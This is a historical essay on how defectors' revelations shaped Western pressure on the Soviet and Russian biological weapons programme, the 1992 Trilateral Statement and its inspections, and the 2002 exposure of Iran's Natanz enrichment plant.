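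The protest reached Gorbachev within a day. On 15 May, at his request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the military industry, sent him a letter about the programme. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and thinks it shows that officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. But according to the CISSM slides, Zaikov did admit that by 1985 the Defence Ministry had "12 recipes and means for using them", adding that the Americans were doing the same. Whatever Gorbachev had known before, he could no longer honestly claim to be unaware of the programme.

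The same people were also handling the rest of the arms agenda. Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo (1990) record that Zaikov, Yazov, Shevardnadze, the head of the KGB and others signed a note on 15 May about talks with the US secretary of state, James Baker, who was due in Moscow the next day. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved their negotiating instructions on 16 May.

On 17 May Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing at a monastery in Zagorsk, with only two interpreters in the car. Baker handed him a short paper on what the Americans knew. Baker recalled Shevardnadze saying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out". The CISSM slides list Zagorsk as the site of one of the Defence Ministry's biological weapons institutes.

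The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat, the organisations accused, then wrote the formal reply to the démarche. When a Biopreparat deputy director brought the text to the Foreign Ministry, Karpov said he knew what the man did for a living and that "none of what is written here is true", but he was in no position to stop the reply.

Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev in private at Camp David on 2 June. The summit's main subjects included the future of Europe, German unification, the Soviet economic crisis and Moscow's stand-off with the Baltic republics (National Security Archive, 2020). Leitenberg is harsh about Bush's performance. He says that Bush kept hedging with phrases such as "I'm not sure" and would not deliver the CIA's ten-page summary himself. Leitenberg bases this on Soviet papers and a book by Gorbachev, which he treats with some caution. During these exchanges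 Gorbachev first promised to find out, then said that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, then added that he had heard the Americans did.

Thatcher then met Gorbachev in Moscow on 8 June. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union (Prime Minister's visit to the Soviet Union, June 1990)* (2016), a list of the papers in the Downing Street file, includes a Foreign Office briefing on biological weapons from a week earlier. The catalogue description of the official record of the meeting, the Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016), also includes the subject, so they evidently discussed it.

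It was a small part of a long and friendly conversation. *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin* (Powell, 1990), a letter by Thatcher's private secretary, says that the two and a half hours were mainly of interest for Gorbachev's views on Germany and NATO. Thatcher promised Gorbachev her full support for his reforms, in public and in private. Less than four weeks after Zaikov's letter, Gorbachev told her that a united Germany should confirm its renunciation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

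Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper in July, and this time Soviet officials prepared the answer carefully. They met in Zaikov's office on 27 and 30 July to write what Shevardnadze would tell Baker in Siberia on 1 August. Both a draft, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), and the final talking points, *Biological weapons*, have survived. Both contain the statement "We have no biological weapons" and limit the denial of treaty violations to the present, which avoids the previous fifteen years. The final text adds that the leadership had issued instructions to ensure strict compliance, and proposes joint Soviet-American work on defence against germ weapons.

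The talking points also contain a real concession. Shevardnadze was to offer visits to any biological facility named in the American paper, and to invite American scientists to work at those facilities, in some cases before the end of the year. He was also to press for a Soviet-American agreement on openness by September 1991. Soviet officials presumably thought they could clean up the named sites in time. But a government sure of its secrecy would have had less reason to offer anything, and the earlier protests over Sverdlovsk had not led to an inspection. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here", and remarked that lying is always unproductive.

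### Four sites in January 1991

Arranging the visits took five more months. Britain opposed letting Soviet inspectors see Western laboratories in return, but the two sides eventually agreed to inspect each other. In January 1991 a small British and American team, including Davis, spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. They saw four supposedly civilian sites, one in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and one near Novosibirsk in Siberia. They did not visit any of the Defence Ministry's institutes.

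According to Davis, everything was spotless, and the hosts used up time with long speeches, allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. At one site he entered a steel test chamber where the light didn't work. When a colleague passed him a small torch, a Soviet official grabbed it and would not let go for some minutes, apparently thinking it was a secret sampling device. The chamber's inner door was badly dented, which Davis took as a sign of explosive tests. His hosts said the door had fitted poorly and workmen had used a hammer on it. At the Siberian site, awkward questions about smallpox stopped the tour for an hour or more while the hosts made telephone calls.

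The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. They had seen equipment that made little sense for civilian work and heard explanations that nobody could believe, but this evidence was still circumstantial. Without Pasechnik, they would hardly have known which buildings to ask for or what to make of a dented door. The visits produced useful intelligence but failed as a check on compliance, because the hosts had months of warning and were not obliged to answer questions.

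The pressure stayed private after that. Later in 1991, the new British prime minister, John Major, challenged Gorbachev in Moscow, reportedly telling him, "We've got the goods on you!" Urban says that until the attempted coup of August 1991, Gorbachev usually answered such approaches by saying he would look into it.

### Why London and Washington said nothing in public

Protecting the source was probably only a minor reason for secrecy in this case. Soviet officials knew exactly who had left and roughly what he knew, so they would have learned less from publication than a violator usually does.

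Politics explains more. In the spring of 1990 the Western governments wanted Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside NATO. They were also negotiating two large arms treaties with him, START on long-range nuclear weapons and CFE on conventional forces in Europe. Lithuania had declared independence in March, and later in the year Gorbachev began to rely on the KGB and the army for support. Leitenberg concludes that Britain and the United States did not want to weaken him further, and calls this "apparently" the best answer available. His caution is sensible because the most relevant British evidence is still closed. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Biological and chemical weapons)*, a catalogue entry for Downing Street's 1989–1991 policy file, lists the file as retained by the government.

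Critics of the private approach can point out that advanced weapons research continued in the meantime. Production also continued, according to the CISSM slides, and was expected to go on until mid-1991. Private handling also let Moscow give the complaint to the programme's own managers. Zaikov wrote the explanation for Gorbachev and hosted the meetings that produced Shevardnadze's denial, while Biopreparat helped to write the formal reply. A front-page story might have forced Gorbachev to ask somebody else and helped the diplomats who had lost the argument in January. Western publics, who were the potential targets, and the other members of the BWC also had a fair claim to know that one of the treaty's three official custodians was breaking it.

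Defenders of the silence can answer that publicity might have done far more harm than good. By Leitenberg's figures, the CFE treaty led to the destruction of 40,000 tanks along with attack aircraft, and START cut the weapons most able to destroy both countries. American senators would probably have been slow to approve new treaties with a government caught breaking an old one, and Soviet hardliners could have used the humiliation against Gorbachev. Publicity had also failed before, when public accusations over Sverdlovsk led to years of elaborate denials.

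The defence is strong for the first half of 1990, when Germany's future was unsettled and a quiet approach had not yet failed. It weakens after January 1991. By then Germany had united, the governments had signed the CFE treaty, and their own experts had returned from the Soviet Union certain that their hosts had lied to them. The governments still had something to lose, because START was not signed until July and Gorbachev was weaker than ever. But they were now putting off disclosure with no obvious end. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in Urban's article of 23 January 1993, more than a year after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

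### How the case answers the four questions

British and American analysts already believed that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed, but Pasechnik told them its scale, its strategic purpose and the names of particular sites. His information also gave political leaders enough confidence to make an accusation they might have to defend. Gorbachev mainly learned from the accusation how much the West knew.

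Documents provide good evidence that the revelation changed Soviet behaviour, within narrow limits. The démarche prompted Zaikov's letter within a day, and the American papers that followed led to the offer of site visits in August. The same documents show that the leadership never decided to tell the truth. The claim that Pasechnik caused the démarche rests mostly on Davis's memory, though the sequence of events is hard to explain otherwise.

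The Soviet stockpile of biological weapons would probably have been removed without Pasechnik. By November 1986, three years before he defected, the Politburo was discussing how to destroy the weapons and the machines that filled them. Leitenberg says this was because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. The destruction was meant to take 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat stretched it into 1990. The American and Soviet governments were also already discussing the BWC. In the State Department's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989), a cable sent five months before he defected, American officials report answering a Soviet request for information. Pasechnik can take more credit for the 1991 visits, because the Soviet offer covered the facilities on a list that the Americans had drawn up largely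 from his debriefing.

Of the four possible outcomes, private pressure clearly followed, at the level of presidents and prime ministers, and it lasted for the rest of Gorbachev's time in office. Talks also followed, but they covered only access to a few buildings and led to an arrangement for visits. There was no wider agreement until the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, which Russia signed after Yeltsin had admitted the violation. The Soviet Union did not comply while Gorbachev was in power. It got rid of some of the weapons, on a timetable set before the defection, but the research and the lying continued until the Soviet state collapsed, and to some extent afterwards.

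## The 1992 Trilateral Statement, Ken Alibek, and the end of the inspections

Mikhail Gorbachev resigned on 25 December 1991. Five weeks later, Britain and Russia declared that they had left the Cold War behind and did not threaten each other's interests, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation* (1992). Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, could admit to the biological weapons programme far more easily than Gorbachev, who had personally denied it to President Bush and would have had to admit a lie. Yeltsin could blame the old Soviet leadership and earn some Western goodwill for doing so.

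But most of the people who ran the programme were still in their jobs. On the day Gorbachev resigned, a Soviet team landed in Moscow after inspecting four American sites, in return for the Western visits of January 1991. One member was Kanatjan Alibekov, a Kazakh doctor and army colonel who was first deputy chief of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian part of the programme. He later took the name Ken Alibek. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), describes a Defence Ministry colonel stopping the bus in Arkansas and climbing a water tower to make sure it was one. The team found old bunkers and derelict production equipment, and Alibek concluded that the Americans had given up germ weapons after 1969.

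His boss at Biopreparat, General Kalinin, nevertheless claimed in a summary attached to the team's report that the visit proved the opposite. The army's biological weapons directorate recommended that Russia continue its offensive research, and Alibek resigned in disgust.

On 11 April 1992 Yeltsin overruled the directorate, at least on paper, by signing a decree affirming that Russia had inherited the Soviet Union's duties under the BWC and that biological programmes in breach of it were illegal. Sources differ on when Russia admitted to having had such a programme. The U.S. State Department now dates the admission to Yeltsin's announcement of 11 April. But *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) records that the department's spokesman, Richard Boucher, told reporters in September 1992 that Russian officials had confirmed the programme only the week before. Both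 accounts may be right, if Yeltsin's officials kept denying the programme for five months after he had admitted it.

Russia also sent the United Nations a declaration that year, on a document called Form F. The BWC's members had agreed in 1991 to use the form to report any offensive or defensive biological research they had done since 1946. Britain and the United States were not satisfied with Russia's declaration and later got Russia to promise a clarification. According to David Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, the form covers only research and development, which is too little to judge the size of a programme. Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in all the visits this section describes, so his account is first-hand, but it gives only one side.

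On 22 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, delivered a new démarche. Kelly says it followed "further defector information" about violations and about the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in St Petersburg, which Pasechnik used to run. Kelly does not name the defector.

### What Russia promised in September

Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 September, senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow. On 14 September they announced the result, a joint statement that people often call the Trilateral Agreement, although it was not a treaty. The text is in the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992).

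All three governments affirmed their "commitment to full compliance" with the BWC. Russia reported that it had stopped offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines, closed its testing facility and dissolved the Defence Ministry department responsible. It had also cut the staff of its military biological programmes by 50% and their research funding by 30%. The remaining staff and funding were presumably for the defensive work that the BWC allows. Yeltsin had ordered an investigation of the St Petersburg institute, to which Western experts were invited.

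The terms for visits depended on who owned the site:

| | Non-military sites | Military sites |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Agreed: any site, at any time | Left to a working group |
| Order of visits | Russian sites first, then comparable American and British ones | Reciprocal |
| Access | Unrestricted, with sampling, interviews and recording | The same, if the working group could agree |
| Limit | Protection of commercial secrets | Protection of confidential information |

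So Russia opened the less important half of the programme. Biopreparat did research and kept factories ready, but the weapons were for the army, and any continuing programme would most likely be in the army's laboratories. Western negotiators probably accepted the most they could get, which was still far more than Gorbachev had offered. A working group on military sites must have looked like a reasonable next step.

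The two sides also seem to have understood reciprocity differently from the start. The statement promised "comparable visits" to American and British sites after the first visits to Russia. But according to Dybvik, an American official told reporters on the day it was published that Russians could visit civilian laboratories in the United States only if those first visits went well. One official said the United States did not accept everything Russia had claimed and was not sure that the Russian negotiators knew all the facts.

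### Alibek arrived too late to cause it

Alibek writes in his memoir that Russia signed the agreement "one month before I came to America", which puts his arrival at about October 1992. That timing rules out the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that his defection produced the statement.

The rest of his chronology fits. That summer he asked a businesswoman he knew in New York to find out whether the Americans would help him emigrate, and in July he telephoned her from Malta and learned that he would be welcome. When he visited New York in September, the Americans urged him through her to stay, but he refused to leave his family behind. He spent the last weeks of September in Moscow, selling books and telling his sons they were going on holiday to Kazakhstan. He keeps the details of the escape secret, so the exact day is unknown.

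Alibek may still have had a smaller influence on the statement. American officials knew by July that a former second-in-command of Biopreparat wanted to defect, and this may have made them bolder in August and September. But his memoir mentions only a request for help before he left, not any information. The unnamed source behind the August démarche is much more likely to have influenced the statement. Alibek could conceivably have been that source, but nothing in his account or Kelly's suggests it.

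Pasechnik's evidence had led to the exchange of visits, and the visits in turn helped to produce the next defector, Alibek. He resigned because Kalinin misused the Soviet team's report, and he got the telephone number he used from an American defence official who had escorted the team in December 1991.

### What he changed, and how far to believe him

During his first year in America, Alibek answered questions nearly every weekday in an office in Virginia. He had helped to run the whole network, while Pasechnik had run one institute, and Kelly agrees that Alibek had the better overview. Alibek had also been on the Soviet side during the January 1991 visits and could confirm that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. His information helped Western teams plan and interpret the visits that followed the statement.

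Alibek seems to have had little early effect on wider policy. By his account, the officials who questioned him mostly wanted to know how much of the old stockpile and production capacity was gone. When he urged them to watch Russia's biological laboratories as closely as its nuclear arsenal, they replied that they should treat the research as peaceful until they had a compelling reason not to.

Alibek went public in 1998 and published *Biohazard* the next year. He wrote that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox, and that in 1988 he had helped army officers plan to put anthrax on SS-18 intercontinental missiles. A named insider was now describing firsthand what governments had discussed mostly in private. His effect on public opinion is hard to judge because other events, such as the discoveries in Iraq, were also drawing attention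 to germ weapons.

Other evidence supports much of the book. Alibek wrote of more than forty sites, which fits Leitenberg's later count, though Leitenberg may also have relied partly on defectors. When Western teams visited three more of the sites, they found large-scale production capacity in hardened buildings, test chambers for airborne germs and space for weapons-filling lines. Some of the research that worried Alibek was published in scientific journals. In 1997, for instance, scientists at Obolensk, one of Biopreparat's main institutes, reported making an anthrax strain that could resist vaccines.

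Alibek's claims about what others intended are weaker than his accounts of what he had seen. He inferred from published work on vaccinia, a harmless relative of smallpox, that Russian scientists were still pursuing a combined smallpox and Ebola weapon. Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called the idea "sheer fantasy". Alibek conceded that he could not know whether anyone had made such a weapon.

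Like Pasechnik, Alibek had limited clearance and saw only part of the programme. According to Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme with Leitenberg, what Biopreparat's staff knew of military plans often came from informal conversation with army scientists. The military officers who ran the programme have never spoken about it except to deny it. So Alibek is a good witness on laboratories and factories but a poorer one on war plans. At the SS-18 meeting he worked out how long production would take, but nobody told him which cities were the targets, and he does not claim to have seen a loaded missile.

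The book's figures are also puzzling. One missile took about 400 kilograms of anthrax, so if hundreds of tons were already in storage, it is unclear why the officers needed ten to fourteen days of fresh production. The stored material may have been in the wrong form, or some of the tonnage may have been what the factories could have made in a war, not what they had made.

Alibek heard about the April decree from a former colleague. He remembers a 50% cut in defensive research, while Russia told the Americans and British that it had cut staff by 50% and funding by 30%. This small slip shows that his details are less precise for events after he left the organisation.

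### Visits in both directions

The first activity under the statement was the inquiry into the St Petersburg institute, from 18 to 21 November 1992. A panel of senior Russian academics was supposed to investigate while American and British experts observed, but Kelly writes that the observers ended up asking the questions while the panel watched. The panel concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

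Negotiators then worked until May 1993 on rules to protect commercial secrets. The rules introduced "managed access", which lets hosts limit what visitors see, record or sample. American and British teams went to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993, and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994, just before a summit between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. Visits required about 24 hours' notice, although travel often made it longer.

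The worst arguments were about what counted as one site. The agreed round covered four sites, and three had neighbouring facilities that looked suspicious. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors wanted to see, and the Russians denied that Pokrov had any connection with a related research institute. The Russians would open an adjoining facility only if the visitors gave up another site on the list. A legal definition of the site eventually prevailed, so the teams could not fully explore the adjoining facilities.

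Even so, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors saw signs of work since 1975, the year the BWC took effect, that made little sense for civilian production. They did not find what Kelly calls the proverbial "smoking gun". Including the January 1991 visits, Western teams saw seven different sites, none of them military.

In February 1994, Russian inspectors visited two of the drug company Pfizer's sites in the United States, at Vigo in Indiana and Groton in Connecticut, and a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York. At Vigo they found a derelict plant that the US government had equipped to make anthrax weapons at the end of the Second World War. Pfizer was so anxious about its secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. In March they went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company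 had actually packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. It handled the visit comfortably, with some help from government advisers.

The talks then deteriorated. At a London meeting in April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and the Russians gave nothing in return. New rules limited visits to two days and required both sides to agree on the objectives beforehand. In October Russia finally gave a presentation on its offensive work, but the presentation fell well short of what the others expected. The three sides never agreed on access to military sites or to sites in other former Soviet republics.

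The problem of the other republics may have been real. Alibek says that in June 1992, two months after Yeltsin's decree, officials at Kazakhstan's defence ministry showed him a draft agreement to run the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk jointly with Biopreparat. They offered to make him a general if he would command a new "medical-biological directorate". He suspected that Kalinin was behind it, though he had no proof.

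Senior diplomats met once more in October 1995. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, who never replied. Russian obstruction had already worn the process down, and the lack of an American reply ended it. In November 1996 Grigory Berdennikov, who had led the Russian side at the Moscow meeting four years earlier, told a BWC conference that Russia had never developed, produced or stored biological weapons. He may have been distinguishing Russia from the Soviet Union.

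Kelly puts much of the blame on reciprocity. The Western governments wanted to investigate a suspected violator, and a suspect does not normally have the right to search the investigator. Once Russia had that right, it could answer every awkward question with one of its own. This criticism is fair, but Kelly also admits that reciprocity kept the process alive, and Russian officials probably would not have opened their laboratories without it. Kelly notes, too, that the parts of the statement most useful to Russia, such as help with converting weapons plants, never got going, so Moscow was getting little in return for the increasing access it was asked to give.

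### How the visits helped to sink the 2001 protocol

The three-country talks failed while all the BWC's members were negotiating an inspection system. In the *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (1998), Clinton and Yeltsin urged members to finish a legally binding text "at the earliest possible date". The next American administration rejected the draft in July 2001.

Kelly traces part of that decision to the Russian visits. Pfizer's anger spread through the American drug industry, whose trade association then opposed the protocol. He calls this a contributory factor, which seems about right given the government's other objections. The visits had this effect even though, in his judgement, they probably did not threaten any commercial secrets.

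On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence research that came close to the treaty's limits. According to diplomats cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002), Washington had left the work out of its annual declarations. The disclosure did not revive the negotiations. At the review conference that began in November, the American delegate, John Bolton, publicly accused several countries of cheating, and some delegates suspected him of trying to change the subject. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the Americans proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the chairman had to adjourn the meeting for a year.

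Russia kept a low profile during the protocol talks, then became eager to restart them once the United States had blocked them. *1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, on the blog Arms Control Wonk, later pointed out that the United States was accusing Russia of cheating after blocking a protocol that might have tested the accusation. But after his experience in Russia, Kelly thought that no inspection procedure yet devised for the BWC could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

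### Russia's military sites today

American officials are now much more certain about Russia than Kelly was. In 2002 he described wide disagreement among Western experts over whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival. The US government first stated outright that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating the BWC in April 2021, according to the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, although it did not raise the matter formally within the convention. The U.S. State Department (2025) repeated the charge in its April 2025 compliance report, which concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use biological agents for a range of military purposes.

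Outsiders can check little of the evidence in the report. The main item they can check is an expensive renovation, still under way in 2024, at the Defence Ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). The institute once worked on turning viruses into weapons, but outsiders can't tell from new buildings what its staff do now. Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites to the United Nations, and it has made disclosing information about the Soviet programme a crime. The two governments did not discuss the issue in 2024.

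That secrecy is suspicious, but it doesn't settle the question. Kelly thought it only "remotely possible" that Russia and Iraq had both truly ended their programmes. After the 2003 invasion, it became clear that Iraq had ended its programme. The American judgement on Russia may well be correct and may rest on good classified intelligence, but the public can't tell.

Recent news has not helped much. In October 2026 a worker at a plague institute in the Irkutsk region of Siberia died of pneumonia. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that Russia denied a plague accident, and that the World Health Organization asked what had killed her and why officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. Russia's anti-plague institutes supported the Soviet weapons programme, but this one is not a military site, and nothing public links the death to weapons work.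 *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry alleged that newly declassified American documents supported its claims about military research in Ukrainian laboratories.

### How much the defectors achieved

Alibek's information was new to the Americans, especially on the scale of the programme and how its parts fitted together, but it came after the agreement. The information behind the August démarche was apparently also new, and it came before the agreement. Kelly connects it to the démarche, and the September statement describes the St Petersburg investigation as a response to American and British concerns. This is decent evidence that a defector got Yeltsin to order that investigation, but no public document shows that a defector persuaded him to outlaw the whole programme in April. Kelly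 thinks Western pressure encouraged Yeltsin's admission, and only the pressure that began with Pasechnik came early enough to have done so.

The Soviet collapse probably mattered more than any informant. Gorbachev had faced much the same accusation for a year and a half without giving way, but Yeltsin banned the programme within four months of Gorbachev's resignation. Yeltsin also had reasons to please the West. In September 1992 an American official said the Russians understood that their record on germ weapons would affect the START treaty and the new chemical weapons convention. Even so, without Pasechnik's evidence, Western governments might not have known what to ask of Yeltsin, or pressed him so hard.

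Private pressure, talks and a signed agreement followed, which is more than most revelations achieve. Russia only partly complied. It dismantled some equipment at Obolensk, and the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk switched to other uses, though Kelly is unsure how much of this the agreement caused. Lack of money was part of the cause at Obolensk and other struggling institutes. The visits ended in March 1994, eighteen months after the statement, and the last letter, sent two years later, went unanswered. No American or British inspector got into the military laboratories under the agreement.

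## The exposure of Natanz in 2002 and the talks with Iran

Iran's secret nuclear plant at Natanz was exposed in August 2002. Iran belonged to the NPT, its safeguards agreement had been in force since 1974, and IAEA inspectors had some legal power to ask questions. Western governments had no such international inspectorate to send when they learned about Soviet germ laboratories. The Natanz case therefore shows what a revelation can do when an institution already exists to follow it up.

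Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium fourteen months after the exposure of Natanz, but the exposure may not have been the cause. American intelligence already knew about the site, and the United States had invaded Iraq in the meantime. The halt was also temporary, and Iran was enriching again by early 2006.

### What the plant was for, and when Iran had to declare it

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a centrifuge plant, operators turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast, so that the heavier molecules drift outwards and the gas near the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands together. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between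 3% and 5%, while a bomb usually needs about 90%.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 4%. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. The same is true of real plants, although they also lose some uranium-235 along the way. This is why Iran Watch's *Iran at a Nuclear Crossroads* warned that Iran could rapidly convert a plant built for reactor fuel to make bomb material.

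The NPT does not forbid enrichment, but it required Iran to declare its nuclear material and the facilities that handled it. Under the rule Iran then followed, it had to send the IAEA the design of a new plant 180 days before any nuclear material arrived. Most other countries had accepted a stricter rule from the early 1990s, which required them to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted it only in February 2003. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that year, Iran's failure to disclose the Natanz plant therefore broke no commitment if, as Iran claimed, it had not yet put nuclear material through the machines there.

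The exiles had therefore exposed something alarming but possibly legal. Any case that Iran had broken its agreement would need other evidence.

### The press conference of 14 August 2002

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is the political wing of the People's Mojahedin, an exile movement that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. In 2002 the movement had an armed force in Iraq, under Saddam Hussein's protection, and the US government listed it as a terrorist organisation.

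Its American spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two secret sites in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002). One, at Arak, was for heavy water, which certain reactors need, including a type well suited to making plutonium. He said Iran's atomic energy organisation was building the other, at Natanz, under cover of a project to stop deserts spreading. By his account, construction had begun two years earlier and would finish in three months, after which technicians would install the equipment. Jafarzadeh named the two building contractors and described a dispute with the local governor's office, which had not been told what the project was. He also named a front company, Kala-Electric, its director and its street address in Tehran.

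He did not say what Natanz was for, at least in the prepared text. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the next day, reports that the group's officials called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. This was an important mistake, because fuel production normally means turning uranium into rods for a reactor, which does not in itself bring a country closer to a bomb. Later accounts tend to correct the mistake without mentioning it. For example, the Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, a timeline of warnings about Iran, reports that the group announced an underground enrichment plant.

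Jafarzadeh also said that Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years, which it did not do, and made many allegations about chemical and biological weapons. But some of what he said about Natanz fits what inspectors later found. The Wisconsin Project (2003) reported that by February 2003 Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in a pilot plant there, which is roughly what his schedule implied. The company name turned out to be his most useful detail. In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at the workshop of Kalaye Electric, as the name is usually spelled. Iran had failed to declare those tests, as it was required to do.

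### Who found the site

Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, has long argued that the exiles discovered nothing. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on the blog he founded, relies mainly on a December 2002 article by the reporter Mark Hibbs in a trade newsletter. According to Hibbs's sources, American analysts had been growing more suspicious for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. They had high-resolution satellite pictures and information about what Iran was buying. The United States briefed the IAEA about six months before the article appeared and gave it the exact coordinates of Natanz and Arak. The agency assigned a handful of staff to study commercial satellite photographs of both sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press.

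American officials made similar claims later. George Tenet, who ran the CIA in 2002, said it was "flat wrong" that Natanz had surprised American intelligence. In 2005 *Newsweek* quoted current and former officials as saying that policymakers had already seen all the group's major revelations in classified reports. These statements are somewhat less reliable because the agencies had just been badly wrong about Iraq and wanted credit for getting Iran right. But Hibbs published before that embarrassment, and ElBaradei had no obvious reason to flatter the CIA. Reuters (2003) reported in February that the IAEA had been unaware of the sites the previous August, but ElBaradei was in a better position to know, so Reuters was probably repeating what most people believed at the time.

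The exile group has continued to claim that it discovered Natanz. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) describes a press release in which the group quoted John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, as saying that Iran made its enrichment work public only after opponents of the regime inside the country revealed it. Lewis points out that Negroponte did not take up that post until 2005, so his remark is weak evidence against Hibbs's dates. At a 2022 conference covered by EU Reporter (2022), the group's American representative still cited Natanz and Arak among its revelations. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, also spoke there.

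The Christian Science Monitor calls it "widely believed" that Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the exile group, but offers no proof. Israel had a motive, and using an exile group would have been a convenient way to hide the source. Lewis thinks somebody, whom he does not name, leaked the group the same information that went to the IAEA, and that the group then got the details wrong.

Jafarzadeh's text does not fit that theory well. It mentions a former prime minister's visit to Natanz "in early August", less than two weeks before the press conference, which a briefing in May or June could not have included. It also mentions a quarrel with a governor's office, which coordinates and satellite photographs would not reveal. Unless the group made these details up, at least some of its information probably came from people near the site. They might have known the contractors and the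 cover story but not that the halls were for centrifuges, which would also explain the mistake about fuel. None of this rules out Israel, which could have had its own informants. A mixture of local sources and a foreign tip seems most likely, but this is a guess.

### What publicity added

Before the press conference, neither Washington nor the IAEA had publicly said what it knew about Natanz. Gerami and Goldschmidt explain that inspectors could not settle the matter without Iran's permission to enter the sites.

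In September, a month after the press conference, Iran told the agency that it was building new facilities for a nuclear fuel cycle, according to the Arms Control Association. The timing suggests that the publicity prompted the disclosure, though the agency may also have been asking questions privately. ElBaradei planned a visit for December, but Iran asked him to postpone it and gave no reason.

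The story became much bigger on 12 December, when CNN broadcast satellite images of Natanz and Arak from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. The institute thought Natanz was probably an enrichment plant, and its analyst Corey Hinderstein was the first person to publicly identify it as a centrifuge site. The next day the State Department spokesman, Richard Boucher, said Iran had "clearly intended to harden and bury" the structures, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003).

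The American government had suspected the plant for a year or more, and denounced it publicly one day after the pictures were on television. The commercial photographs let it make the accusation without revealing how it knew, which it could not easily have done on its own. Carnegie and Carson describe this difficulty in their work on disclosure. The publicity also turned a technical query from the International Atomic Energy Agency into a question that Iran's president had to answer.

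In a later statement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Iran's Clandestine Nuclear Projects*, the exile group also said that Iran stopped expanding the Arak project partly because its suppliers refused to sign new contracts after the press conference. This is plausible, since companies try to avoid scandal, but the only source is the group itself, which wants credit for the effect.

### From the first visit to the Tehran Declaration

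President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged the Natanz plant in a televised speech on 9 February 2003, along with uranium mines and conversion and fuel plants. ElBaradei finally visited Natanz on 21 and 22 February. The larger of the site's two plants was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges, with the first due to arrive in early 2005. Albright and Hinderstein noted in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003) that only about ten countries had such a capability.

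The inspectors then found real breaches, mostly away from Natanz. Iran had imported almost two tonnes of natural uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it, and had processed some of it. In its June 2003 report, excerpted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*, the agency found that Iran had failed to report nuclear material, its later processing and use, and the facilities involved. The agency also asked to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop, but Iran refused for months and allowed it only in August, after refitting the building. The inspectors still found traces of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the traces came from contaminated imported parts, which meant admitting that the parts came from abroad. Later tests largely supported this explanation.

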